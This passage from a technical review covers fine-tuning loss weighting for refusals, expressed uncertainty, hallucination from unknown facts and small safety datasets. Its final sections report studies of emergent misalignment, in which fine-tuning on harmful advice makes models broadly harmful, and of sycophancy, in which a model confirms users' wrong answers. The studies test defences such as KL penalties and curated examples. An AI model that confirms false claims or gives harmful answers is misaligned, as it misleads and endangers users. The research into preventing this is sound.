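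The method takes little extra compute, since it requires only the original model's logits for a few words. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Bach and Tran generally used a larger penalty for high-risk datasets and a smaller one for harmless data, but a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know in advance whether a dataset is high-risk. They also caution that constraints on tokens may not be enough to ensure safety in general.

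The failures that Tian and colleagues observed are one reason for that caution. Their method, SafeHold, protects both the opening of a response and what follows it. It ties the model's full prediction at the first position to the aligned model's, and it trains the model on complete refusals of eight trusted prompts throughout fine-tuning. Across their tests, SafeHold lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended training. The two parts together worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and safety test. The model refused 2.7% of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Most of the other methods have no such measurement.

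### Setting the refusal rate after training

A weighting rule fixes the balance between refusing and answering during training. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, make that balance adjustable afterwards. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary and start each training response with a refusal token if it refuses or a response token if it answers. The trained model predicts one of these tokens before the rest of its response. A developer can choose a threshold and insert the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds that threshold.

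One study fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which look like requests to refuse but deserve an answer. The test set had 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 it should answer. Adding special tokens raised the F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940 before any adjustment. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. Without the contrast examples, the model refused about a third of harmless requests with or without the tokens, so the tokens do not replace suitable data.

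Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests to 22.8%. Separate refusal tokens for five kinds of request gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only two of these kinds, requests that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer, raised the F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

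The model does not always behave as the special token indicates. After a refusal token, it refused in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. After a response token, it answered in 277 cases and refused in 46. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, such as when the model said it had no personal opinions and then summarised the evidence. The probabilities also needed correction, and dividing the logits by 2 cut one measure of calibration error from 0.13 to 0.08.

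A threshold could undo some of the distortions that a weighting rule introduces, though this too is an inference. If focal loss turns a true share of 10% into a probability of about 32%, a threshold of 32% would separate requests the same way a threshold of 10% does after cross-entropy. DFT's distortions are harder to correct because it leaves few intermediate probabilities for a threshold to separate. A newly added token is also likely to start with a low probability, so a developer who uses DFT may need to train the refusal token with ordinary cross-entropy instead.

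## Expressed uncertainty and invented facts

A language model can show uncertainty by giving different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, because no single answer has a high probability. It can also add hedges such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". Training can change one kind of uncertainty without changing the other, because the variation in answers depends on the probabilities of tokens such as names and numbers, while hedging depends on the probabilities of the hedges themselves.

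### Doubt in probabilities and doubt in words

In some models trained to follow instructions, how certain an answer sounds is almost unrelated to how likely the model is to give that answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. The paper measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of the model's sampled answers that did not contradict it, and used GPT-5 to judge how certain the wording sounded. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. Prompting the models to hedge raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

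Faithful Uncertainty Tuning fine-tunes a model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. For each of 5,654 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and estimated the confidence in each one from the other nine. They then chose a phrase from a fixed scale, such as "possible" for a confidence of 0.4 to 0.55, "quite likely" for 0.7 to 0.8 and "certain" above 0.9. A second model worked the phrase into the sentence, or a template added it at the end.

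The three models scored between 0.71 and 0.79 with the phrase inside the sentence, and between 0.59 and 0.73 with it at the end. Training changed the wording a great deal, but the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three sets of questions fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

This result relies on cross-entropy, which trains the model towards the frequencies in the data, here those of the model's own answers. Suppose the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so the first answer carries the phrase "quite likely". By the resting condition derived earlier, focal loss at γ = 2 with a detached weight would lower the first answer's share to 61%, and "quite likely" would then overstate the model's confidence. DFT would raise the share towards 100%, and the phrase would understate the model's confidence. Both effects follow from the formulas, but neither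 has been measured.

### Unknown facts are slow to learn

Fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model cannot already recall. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether learning such facts makes a model more likely to hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. They counted wrong answers to new factual questions as a proxy for hallucination.

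The researchers first sorted question-and-answer pairs by asking PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. The right answer to such a question must usually contain at least one hard token, although the test measures answers rather than token probabilities. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

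The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. With 50 passes, the model learned everything in the training set and did worse on the test. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit:

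test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. If unknown facts make up half the dataset, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The fit explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. For question types absent from training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 for k and −3.0 for u) but had the same signs.

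Training also made the model less accurate on facts it had previously recalled reliably. When trained only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions whose answers it had known best at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. The experiment used one model and short answers, so the exact rate of decline may differ in other settings.

### Why new facts damage old ones

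Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested the model on other facts it had originally known. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

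They then compared three explanations. Training might teach a general habit of answering without knowledge, new facts might use up the model's limited capacity, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model invented places and their countries, giving some places city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Teaching a million invented facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points with city-like names and by at most 4 with random labels. Neither a general habit nor a shortage of capacity easily explains that difference.

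Intermediate cases support the interference explanation. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens in the city-like names with random ones, which moved the names further from real cities in the model's internal representations. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for unaltered names, 7.2 for names with one random token, 3.8 for names with two, and 2.1 for random labels.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model the facts about 2,000 of them. Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know then weakened its attention to the person's name in a question. When every training example about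 one attribute, such as the university, was unknown, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of the attribute in the data greatly reduced the damage.

The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that shared most of their words with the training task but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different words. One study emphasizes the name in the question and the other the words around it, but both found more damage on questions that were more similar to the new material. The random labels caused little harm even though the model learned just as many new facts, which is still hard to explain by attention alone.

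### Ways to limit the damage

Training only some parts of the network can prevent the damage, but the model then doesn't learn the new facts. The table shows results from Kaplan and colleagues for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Feed-forward layers are the parts of the network that process each position separately.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
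| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

A KL penalty let the model learn the new facts and keep the old ones. The reference model was a copy saved after one pass over the known facts. With the penalty, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Penalizing changes to the parameters did not achieve this. On the Alpaca instructions, accuracy on known facts ended at 85.2% with the KL penalty and 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, and a judge rated the model's answers slightly higher with the penalty.

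Dang and colleagues changed the order of the data instead. Their method, KnownPatch, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. When known facts made up 20% of the data, KnownPatch brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts and restored much of the attention to names. Mixing the same examples in at random helped less. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the final examples did not cover, so it did more than rehearse particular facts.

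### What a weighting rule would do to unknown facts

These experiments used cross-entropy, with or without an added penalty, so the effect of a weighting rule can only be inferred. Suppose half the answer tokens in a batch belong to known facts and have a probability of 0.9, and the other half belong to unknown facts and have a probability of 0.01. The unknown facts then produce 91% of the gradient under cross-entropy, 99.9% under focal loss at γ = 2 with a detached weight, and 10% under DFT.

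Cross-entropy thus already gives most of the gradient to unknown facts, yet the model learns them slowly. This is probably because the known examples mostly teach one thing, the format of an answer, whereas each unknown fact needs its own change to the parameters. Focal loss would probably shorten the delay between learning the format and learning the new facts, leaving developers less time to stop training between the two. DFT would lengthen the delay, but it would also hold back any new facts that the dataset is meant to teach.

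Focal loss would also reduce the benefit of KnownPatch. At γ = 2, a known answer with p = 0.95 keeps only 0.25% of its loss, so a few known facts at the end of training would have little influence unless the whole batch were easy and the optimiser restored the step size.

Weighting tokens probably can't reduce interference without also reducing learning. Kaplan and colleagues model the network as a memory in which each training step on a new fact also shifts the scores of stored facts, in proportion to the overlap between their subjects. A weight multiplies the whole step, so it scales learning and interference equally. On this account, a weighting rule changes how soon the damage occurs more than how much damage each learned fact causes. Hardness is also a poor guide to which facts are harmful. "Bergadena" and "Loc_fcfb46ee" are each paired with a country that the model had no way to know,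 so their target tokens should be about equally hard, but their effects differ greatly.

### PRISM and confidence in risky facts

A more selective approach lowers confidence only on facts that seem unreliable. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, mark the parts of each training response that state facts and give every sentence a risk score r between 0 and 1. A sentence inherits a higher score if it depends on a riskier one. Ordinary cross-entropy still applies to every token. On marked tokens, PRISM adds the penalty

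−λ × r × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the target token and λ sets the strength. The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident in the target.

Cross-entropy raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p, and the penalty lowers it in proportion to p. PRISM averages cross-entropy over all tokens but the penalty over fact tokens alone. If a quarter of the tokens are fact tokens, λ is 0.1 and r is 0.3, the two effects balance at p = 0.89. Above that point, training lowers the target's probability, which no non-negative weight on cross-entropy can do directly.

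The penalty applies only while the target is the model's first choice and would remain so after losing a fraction r of its probability. This stops the penalty from promoting another equally unsupported token. A token with the maximum risk score of 1 therefore never receives the penalty, because another token would always overtake it.

Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. General skill did not fall on average, though most of the general gain for Qwen3-8B came from IFEval, where its score rose from 45.7 to 61.9. Qwen3-4B scored below SFT on both the factual and general averages at λ = 0.01, above it on both at 0.1, and below it again at 0.5, so gains of half a point could be chance.

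Two of the three factual tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether a response agreed with a supplied text. The tests therefore measure how well a model uses the text it is given more than whether it invents facts from memory, and they do not measure whether it expresses more doubt.

### Hedges and open positions

Hedges often appear where a sentence could continue in several ways. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" in 800 worked solutions by reasoning models (*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*). The models that later learned well from these solutions gave both words low probability, and their predictions had high entropy where the words appeared.

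When the model is undecided about the next word and gives a hedge low probability, DFT would give the hedge little weight, while focal loss and EAFT, which weights by entropy, would give it a lot. If the model is confident in a direct answer but the text contains a hedge, EAFT also gives the hedge little weight. An entropy-based rule would therefore preserve hedges where the model is already undecided but do little to teach a confident model to express doubt.

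Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of removing expressed doubt through training. They asked five models to solve problems "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 correct solutions from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. The table shows the percentage of AIME24 problems solved in one attempt, and the drop as a number of problems.

| Model | Before | After training without expressed doubt | Problems lost, out of 30 |
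|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |

Every model got worse, although all the training solutions were correct. The three Qwen models each solved only two to four fewer problems, but the 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 24 solved problems to 13. The comparison lacks a control in which the same models train on 800 of their own solutions with the expressions of doubt left in. Some of the drop could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, from shorter solutions, or from choosing problems that the models could solve without expressing doubt.

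Two other tests suggest that the words themselves matter. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway through and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Fewer did when the solution continued without the phrase, and almost none when only the last tenth of it remained. Blocking nine words of this kind in two reasoning models lowered their scores by around 10%. Although expressing doubt can improve reasoning, it was a poor sign of actual error. When four reasoning models questioned a step without any visible mistake, their solution was wrong only 24.4% of the time on average.

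The fine-tuning experiment changed the training text, not the token weights. Giving "Wait" a weight of zero in an ordinary solution removes the direct pressure to produce it but adds no pressure against it. When a solution expresses no doubt, another word appears where "Wait" might have been, so each training step lowers the probability of "Wait". The experiment shows that 800 examples can be enough to change how often a model expresses doubt, but it doesn't show what a reweighted loss would do.

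The logit formula gives a rough estimate of how each loss affects expressed doubt. Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, and the training text always continues with "So". The gradient that lowers the logit of "Wait" has size 0.1 under cross-entropy, 0.09 under DFT and 0.001 under focal loss at γ = 2. If the text always continues with "Wait", the gradients that raise its logit are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.73. DFT would therefore remove expressions of doubt almost as fast as cross-entropy but teach them ten times more slowly. Focal loss would barely reduce them in the first case and would still teach them in the second, whether or not the doubt was justified.

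### A token for "I don't know"

Another way to train expressed doubt is to make it a target. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a special token, [IDK], to the vocabulary. Whenever the model prefers a wrong token, part of the target moves from the correct token to [IDK]. The share that moves is

λ = ½ × (1 − p_correct / p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the model's first choice. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one has 0.6, λ is 0.42, so the target becomes 58% for the correct token and 42% for [IDK].

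A detached weight of 0.58 on the correct token would shrink the whole update, reducing the push against the wrong token from 0.6 to 0.35. The [IDK] loss keeps that push at 0.6 and trains the model to put some probability on [IDK]. However, the loss does not measure how many continuations are plausible. If twenty options are equally likely, λ is zero, but if the model slightly prefers a synonym of the word in the text, the loss teaches it to express ignorance about a choice of wording. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names.

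They trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens of general text. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the reported precision and recall. The remaining questions went unanswered. The threshold method withholds answers whose first token has a low probability. Semantic entropy samples several answers and withholds them all unless most of them have the same meaning.

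| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | PopQA, right | PopQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Probability threshold | 41.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| [IDK] training | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the new token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the wrong answers but also about two in five of the right ones. Semantic entropy came fairly close to these results without any training, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model's probabilities. However, semantic entropy needs several samples per question, while the trained model needs one.

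The loss needs two safeguards, the factor of ½ and an extra penalty on [IDK] when the model is right. Without them, the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, became unstable. Their initial probability for [IDK] was so small that the software rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients very large.

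### Labels that depend on what the model can answer

Refusal-aware tuning teaches a model to express uncertainty in words. Here, a refusal means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not declining a harmful request. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a model answer every training question. They then added "I am sure" after the training answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They trained the model on these answers with plain cross-entropy.

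Each model's score measures how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On an unfamiliar part of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning on the same questions, scoring 74.6 compared with 78.1. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods differed by little more than a point on any test.

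R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the text even when the model is unsure, so the model still trains on unknown facts. Given the results of Gekhman and colleagues, this could increase invented answers over a long training run, though R-Tuning used only one pass. Gekhman and colleagues instead replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer then stayed at 61.8% from the early stopping point to the end of training. Without the replacement, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% over the same period.

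The first figure covers only the 58.7% of questions that the model answered at the early stopping point. Per 100 questions asked, the model gave about 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the replacement. The new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 and right answers by about 7.

### GRAIT and needless abstention

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, use weights to reduce that cost. They also replace unknown answers with "I don't know", then choose which of these examples to train on and how much each should count. The weights depend on gradients. A training step on one example lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions, which the dot product of the two gradients measures. For each "I don't know" example with gradient g, they compute

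s = g · (G_unknown − G_known)

where G_unknown is the average gradient for saying "I don't know" to unknown questions and G_known is the average for saying it to known ones. The weight is e^(s/τ), rescaled so that the weights average 1. An example counts for more if it teaches the model to abstain on unknown questions without also teaching it to abstain on known ones.

The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers on MMLU. The model abstained on nearly all the remaining questions.

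| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, right / wrong | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.6 / 52.8 | 66.8 / 33.1 |
| R-Tuning | 44.5 / 39.6 | 63.9 / 21.6 |
| GRAIT | 43.5 / 27.1 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| GRAIT without weights | 42.8 / 26.5 | 49.6 / 7.0 |
| GRAIT without gradient-based selection | 44.7 / 39.8 | 64.1 / 21.4 |

The weights had a small effect, raising the share of right answers by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points across both models and four tests. The choice of examples mattered far more. Without gradient-based selection, wrong answers on MMLU rose by 12.7 points for the first model and 14.5 for the second. GRAIT also selects the known examples that the model answers most reliably. When Zhu and colleagues chose known examples at random instead, wrong answers from the second model rose from 6.9% to 20.5%.

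GRAIT also shows how hard it is to avoid needless abstention. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 16 fewer questions per 100 correctly than before. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.886 between how strongly an example teaches a model to abstain on questions it can't answer and how strongly it teaches the model to abstain on questions it can. Few examples teach the first without the second, so reweighting them can help only a little.

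### Changing weights and changing labels

PaLM 2-S could not answer a question about where Benedict is located. The training answer was "Hubbard County", and the model's guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico. Giving the training answer a weight of zero avoids teaching the model an unknown fact, but the model can still guess. Changing the training answer can address the guessing. Replacing it with "I don't know" trains the model to stop, while adding a hedge to the model's own guess, as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does, lets it guess while expressing uncertainty.

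New labels take more work to produce because they depend on the model, and one model may lack a fact that another has. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their dataset. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needed less computation, taking 15 hours to produce the data and 2.5 hours to train a model on one H100 processor. A hardness-based weight needs no such preparation, but it cannot distinguish an unknown fact from an unusual word.

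The choice of loss still matters after relabelling. If a model cannot predict which questions in a group it will get wrong, the earlier calculation for mixed responses applies. Cross-entropy then preserves the share of "I don't know" labels, while focal loss increases a small share and DFT nearly removes it. Plain cross-entropy is therefore safer for examples that teach a model to express uncertainty, although this conclusion rests on the formulas and on experiments that used only cross-entropy.

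## Extra weight on small safety datasets

Safety examples are often a small part of a fine-tuning dataset. Suppose a developer adds 300 of them to 10,000 ordinary examples, making up 2.9% of the total. To make the model learn more from the safety examples, the developer can multiply the loss on their tokens by a fixed number, such as 20. This weight depends only on which set an example came from, so it stays the same however well the model predicts the tokens.

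### Correcting a known imbalance

Statisticians use importance weighting when some kinds of input are rarer in the training data than they will be in use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the weight as a ratio of probabilities:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

An input that is ten times as common in use as in training gets a weight of 10. The weighted training loss then equals, on average, the ordinary loss in use. This holds if the right response to each input is the same in both settings and the training data include every kind of input that occurs in use.

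A relative weight of 20 is the exact correction if safety prompts make up 37.5% of real requests. The ratio of their share of real requests to their share of the training data is then 0.375/0.029, or 12.9. For the other examples it is 0.625/0.971, or 0.64, and 12.9 is 20 times 0.64. Most developers who choose such a weight probably don't expect that many dangerous requests, but choose it because mistakes on these prompts are more serious. That can be a good reason, but the size of the weight then depends on a judgement of how much more serious those mistakes are, and can't be calculated from the number of examples.

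Kimura and Hino note that importance weighting is unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples, and describe damped versions that are more stable but somewhat biased. Raising the ratio to the power 0.5 cuts the relative weight in this example from 20 to 4.5. Dividing p_use by an equal mixture of p_use and p_train cuts it to 2.4.

Weighting safety examples by 20 multiplies the odds of the safety responses by 20 only if the model can't distinguish safety prompts from ordinary ones. If it can, the weight doesn't change the mixture of responses to safety prompts, whereas focal loss and DFT do.

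### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the weights add up to 300 × 20 + 10,000 = 16,000, and their squares add up to 300 × 400 + 10,000 = 130,000. The effective sample size is therefore 16,000² / 130,000, or about 1,970. If the examples are independent and equally variable, a weighted average over all 10,300 is as noisy as an unweighted average over about 1,970.

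| Weight on each safety example | Safety share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 10,300 |
| 5 | 13.0% | 7,557 |
| 20 | 37.5% | 1,969 |
| 100 | 75.0% | 532 |

As the weight grows, the effective size of the whole dataset approaches 300, the number of safety examples, because the ordinary examples contribute very little. The safety examples are weighted equally, so the effective size of the safety set alone is 300 at any weight, or less if many examples are near-copies. A higher weight makes the model fit these examples more closely, including features they share by accident, such as a topic or a stock phrase. It doesn't make the examples more varied or add information about prompts they don't cover.

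### Weighting and repetition

Instead of giving each safety example a weight of 20, the developer could include 20 copies of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent when every training step uses the whole dataset. Language models train on small random batches, where the methods differ. A batch of 64 from the weighted dataset contains 1.9 safety examples on average. About 15% of batches contain none. In a batch with four, they carry 57% of the weight. With 20 copies of each safety example, about 97% of batches contain between 16 and 32 safety examples.

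Weighting therefore gives noisier gradients than copying, as Li and colleagues also prove. If gradients are about the same size in both groups, the average squared gradient of a single example is 5.2 times as large with weighting as with copying. This factor equals 10,300 divided by the effective sample size.

Weighting an example also applies the whole update in one step, using the gradient from before the model has learned anything from that example. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, the target has a probability of 0.1, and plain gradient descent adjusts the logits directly with a step size of 0.1. One step at weight 20 raises the probability to 0.80. Twenty steps at weight 1 raise it only to 0.61, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns.

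*Upsample or Upweight?* tested translation from English, combining a large dataset (40 million sentence pairs for French or 56 million for Czech) with a small one (600,000 pairs for Romanian). Repeating the Romanian data lowered its loss faster than weighting it did at every setting, though both methods reached the same loss given enough training. In the French and Romanian experiment, repeating the Romanian data at rates equivalent to weights of about 16 and 29 made the model overfit that data before it had finished learning French. A model would probably overfit a set of 300 examples much sooner.

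To avoid this, Li and colleagues repeat the scarce data heavily at first and later return to natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, this raised translation quality for the scarcest ones by 3.1 BLEU points compared with using natural proportions throughout, and lowered it by 0.2 for the most common. The schedule could work less well for refusals, because its later phase would consist almost entirely of harmless data. Earlier experiments found that training on such data can undo most of what a model has learned from refusals.

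### Why the effect of a weight can fade

If a network can fit all its training data, example weights may eventually stop affecting its predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with relative weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the classifier labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, they had no clear effect on this number. Classifiers trained with different example weights agreed about as often as classifiers that differed only in their random starting point.

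A network that fits every example doesn't have to trade one off against another. Once it classifies them all correctly, further training lowers the loss by enlarging the logits. For a confident prediction, the cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), where the margin m is the logit gap between the correct class and the other. A weight of 20 changes this to 20 × e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 3)). The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 3, which matters a lot when margins are around 3 but very little when they reach 100.

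*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where that boundary lies. The distance remaining after t steps is bounded by a multiple of 1/log t, so halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights permanently affect the solution.

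Xu and colleagues also find that training approaches the final boundary faster when examples close to it get more weight. This is a theoretical argument for favouring hard examples, but it assumes their labels are right.

Removing examples had a lasting effect, but reweighting the loss did not. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the classifier assigned more test images to the other, and reweighting did not correct this. The weights kept some of their effect with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

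Most language-model fine-tuning stops long before weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In one-pass training, the model has not yet fitted an example when it trains on it, so a weight of 20 should have nearly its full effect.

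The effect of extra weight could fade sooner on the safety examples. A model can learn a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, after which the extra weight changes little because the gradient it multiplies is close to zero. The effect should last longer where similar prompts receive conflicting responses, because the model can't predict all of them with certainty. Both points are inferences from the theory, since neither study tested a model that generates text.

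### Mixing, weighting and a KL penalty

Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers tested whether about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers could prevent it in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on harmful medical advice and wanted it to learn that advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. The advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful in others.

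A model trained with the 300 examples simply mixed into its data overfitted to them and still gave harmful answers to other kinds of question. A higher weight on the examples could prevent this, but the weight needed also made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between safety and medical performance than either method, and also did better than several more complex methods.

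Cross-entropy at weight 20 pushes the model towards the exact wording of 300 texts, even if it already behaves well on those prompts. The KL penalty has no gradient at the start of training, when the model still matches the reference, and it opposes only the changes the medical data cause. It can therefore preserve good behaviour but cannot teach behaviour the reference model lacks.

The quality of the examples may explain part of the gap. They came from a dataset of better and worse answers, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the "better" answers were good only compared with the alternative. The model being trained had not written them, so mixing them in trained it on some flawed text from other sources, whereas the KL penalty used the reference model's own predictions. The researchers suggested repeating the test with answers sampled from the reference model. A more varied set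 of safety examples also worked better in the mixture than the original set.

A second experiment tested sycophancy, meaning that a model confirms a user's wrong answer. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked the model to confirm it. The model learned the mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about medicine and capital cities. The safety data were examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capitals. Again, mixing in these examples was not enough to prevent sycophancy, and weighting them heavily enough to prevent it made the model worse at mathematics. Only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy on the divisor problems themselves. The results varied widely between runs.

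The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from an artificial task in which Gemma learned to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word. New training reversed the colours for one category of trigger words, and accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. When the researchers added examples with one trigger word from another category, the model learned that word but improved little elsewhere. When they used five words from that category, accuracy also rose in categories the added examples did not cover.

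### Choosing the examples

The right few hundred examples can work well at their ordinary weight. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of bad advice on law, medicine and security. To the 5,400 training examples in each dataset, they added 5% of ordinary instruction data, or about 270 examples.

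They chose the best examples by comparing an aligned model with models that they had deliberately misaligned. Each candidate's score is

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where each L is the average loss per token of the response and ε is a small constant. A high score means that the misaligned models predict the response much less well than the aligned one. The misaligned models came from the other three harmful datasets, so the method did not depend on having seen the new kind of harm before.

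The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Random added examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Random prompts, answered by the original model | 1.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
| Selected examples without refusals | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

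The middle column measures whether the model learned its narrow task, so a higher figure is better. The selected examples did the most to prevent general harm, and the model still learned the narrow task. They contained few refusals, because Kaczér and colleagues had removed responses with words such as "sorry" and "cannot" near the start. Refusals had ranked high in the selection, but including them made answers to general questions less coherent.

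Unlike the penalty in the Qwen3-8B experiment, the KL penalty here applied to the harmful training data, so it worked directly against learning from that data. A further test trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38%, while training with the penalty scored 1% or less. But on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

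A KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model that learned only the narrow harm during training with the penalty. When training continued without the penalty, the model became broadly misaligned.

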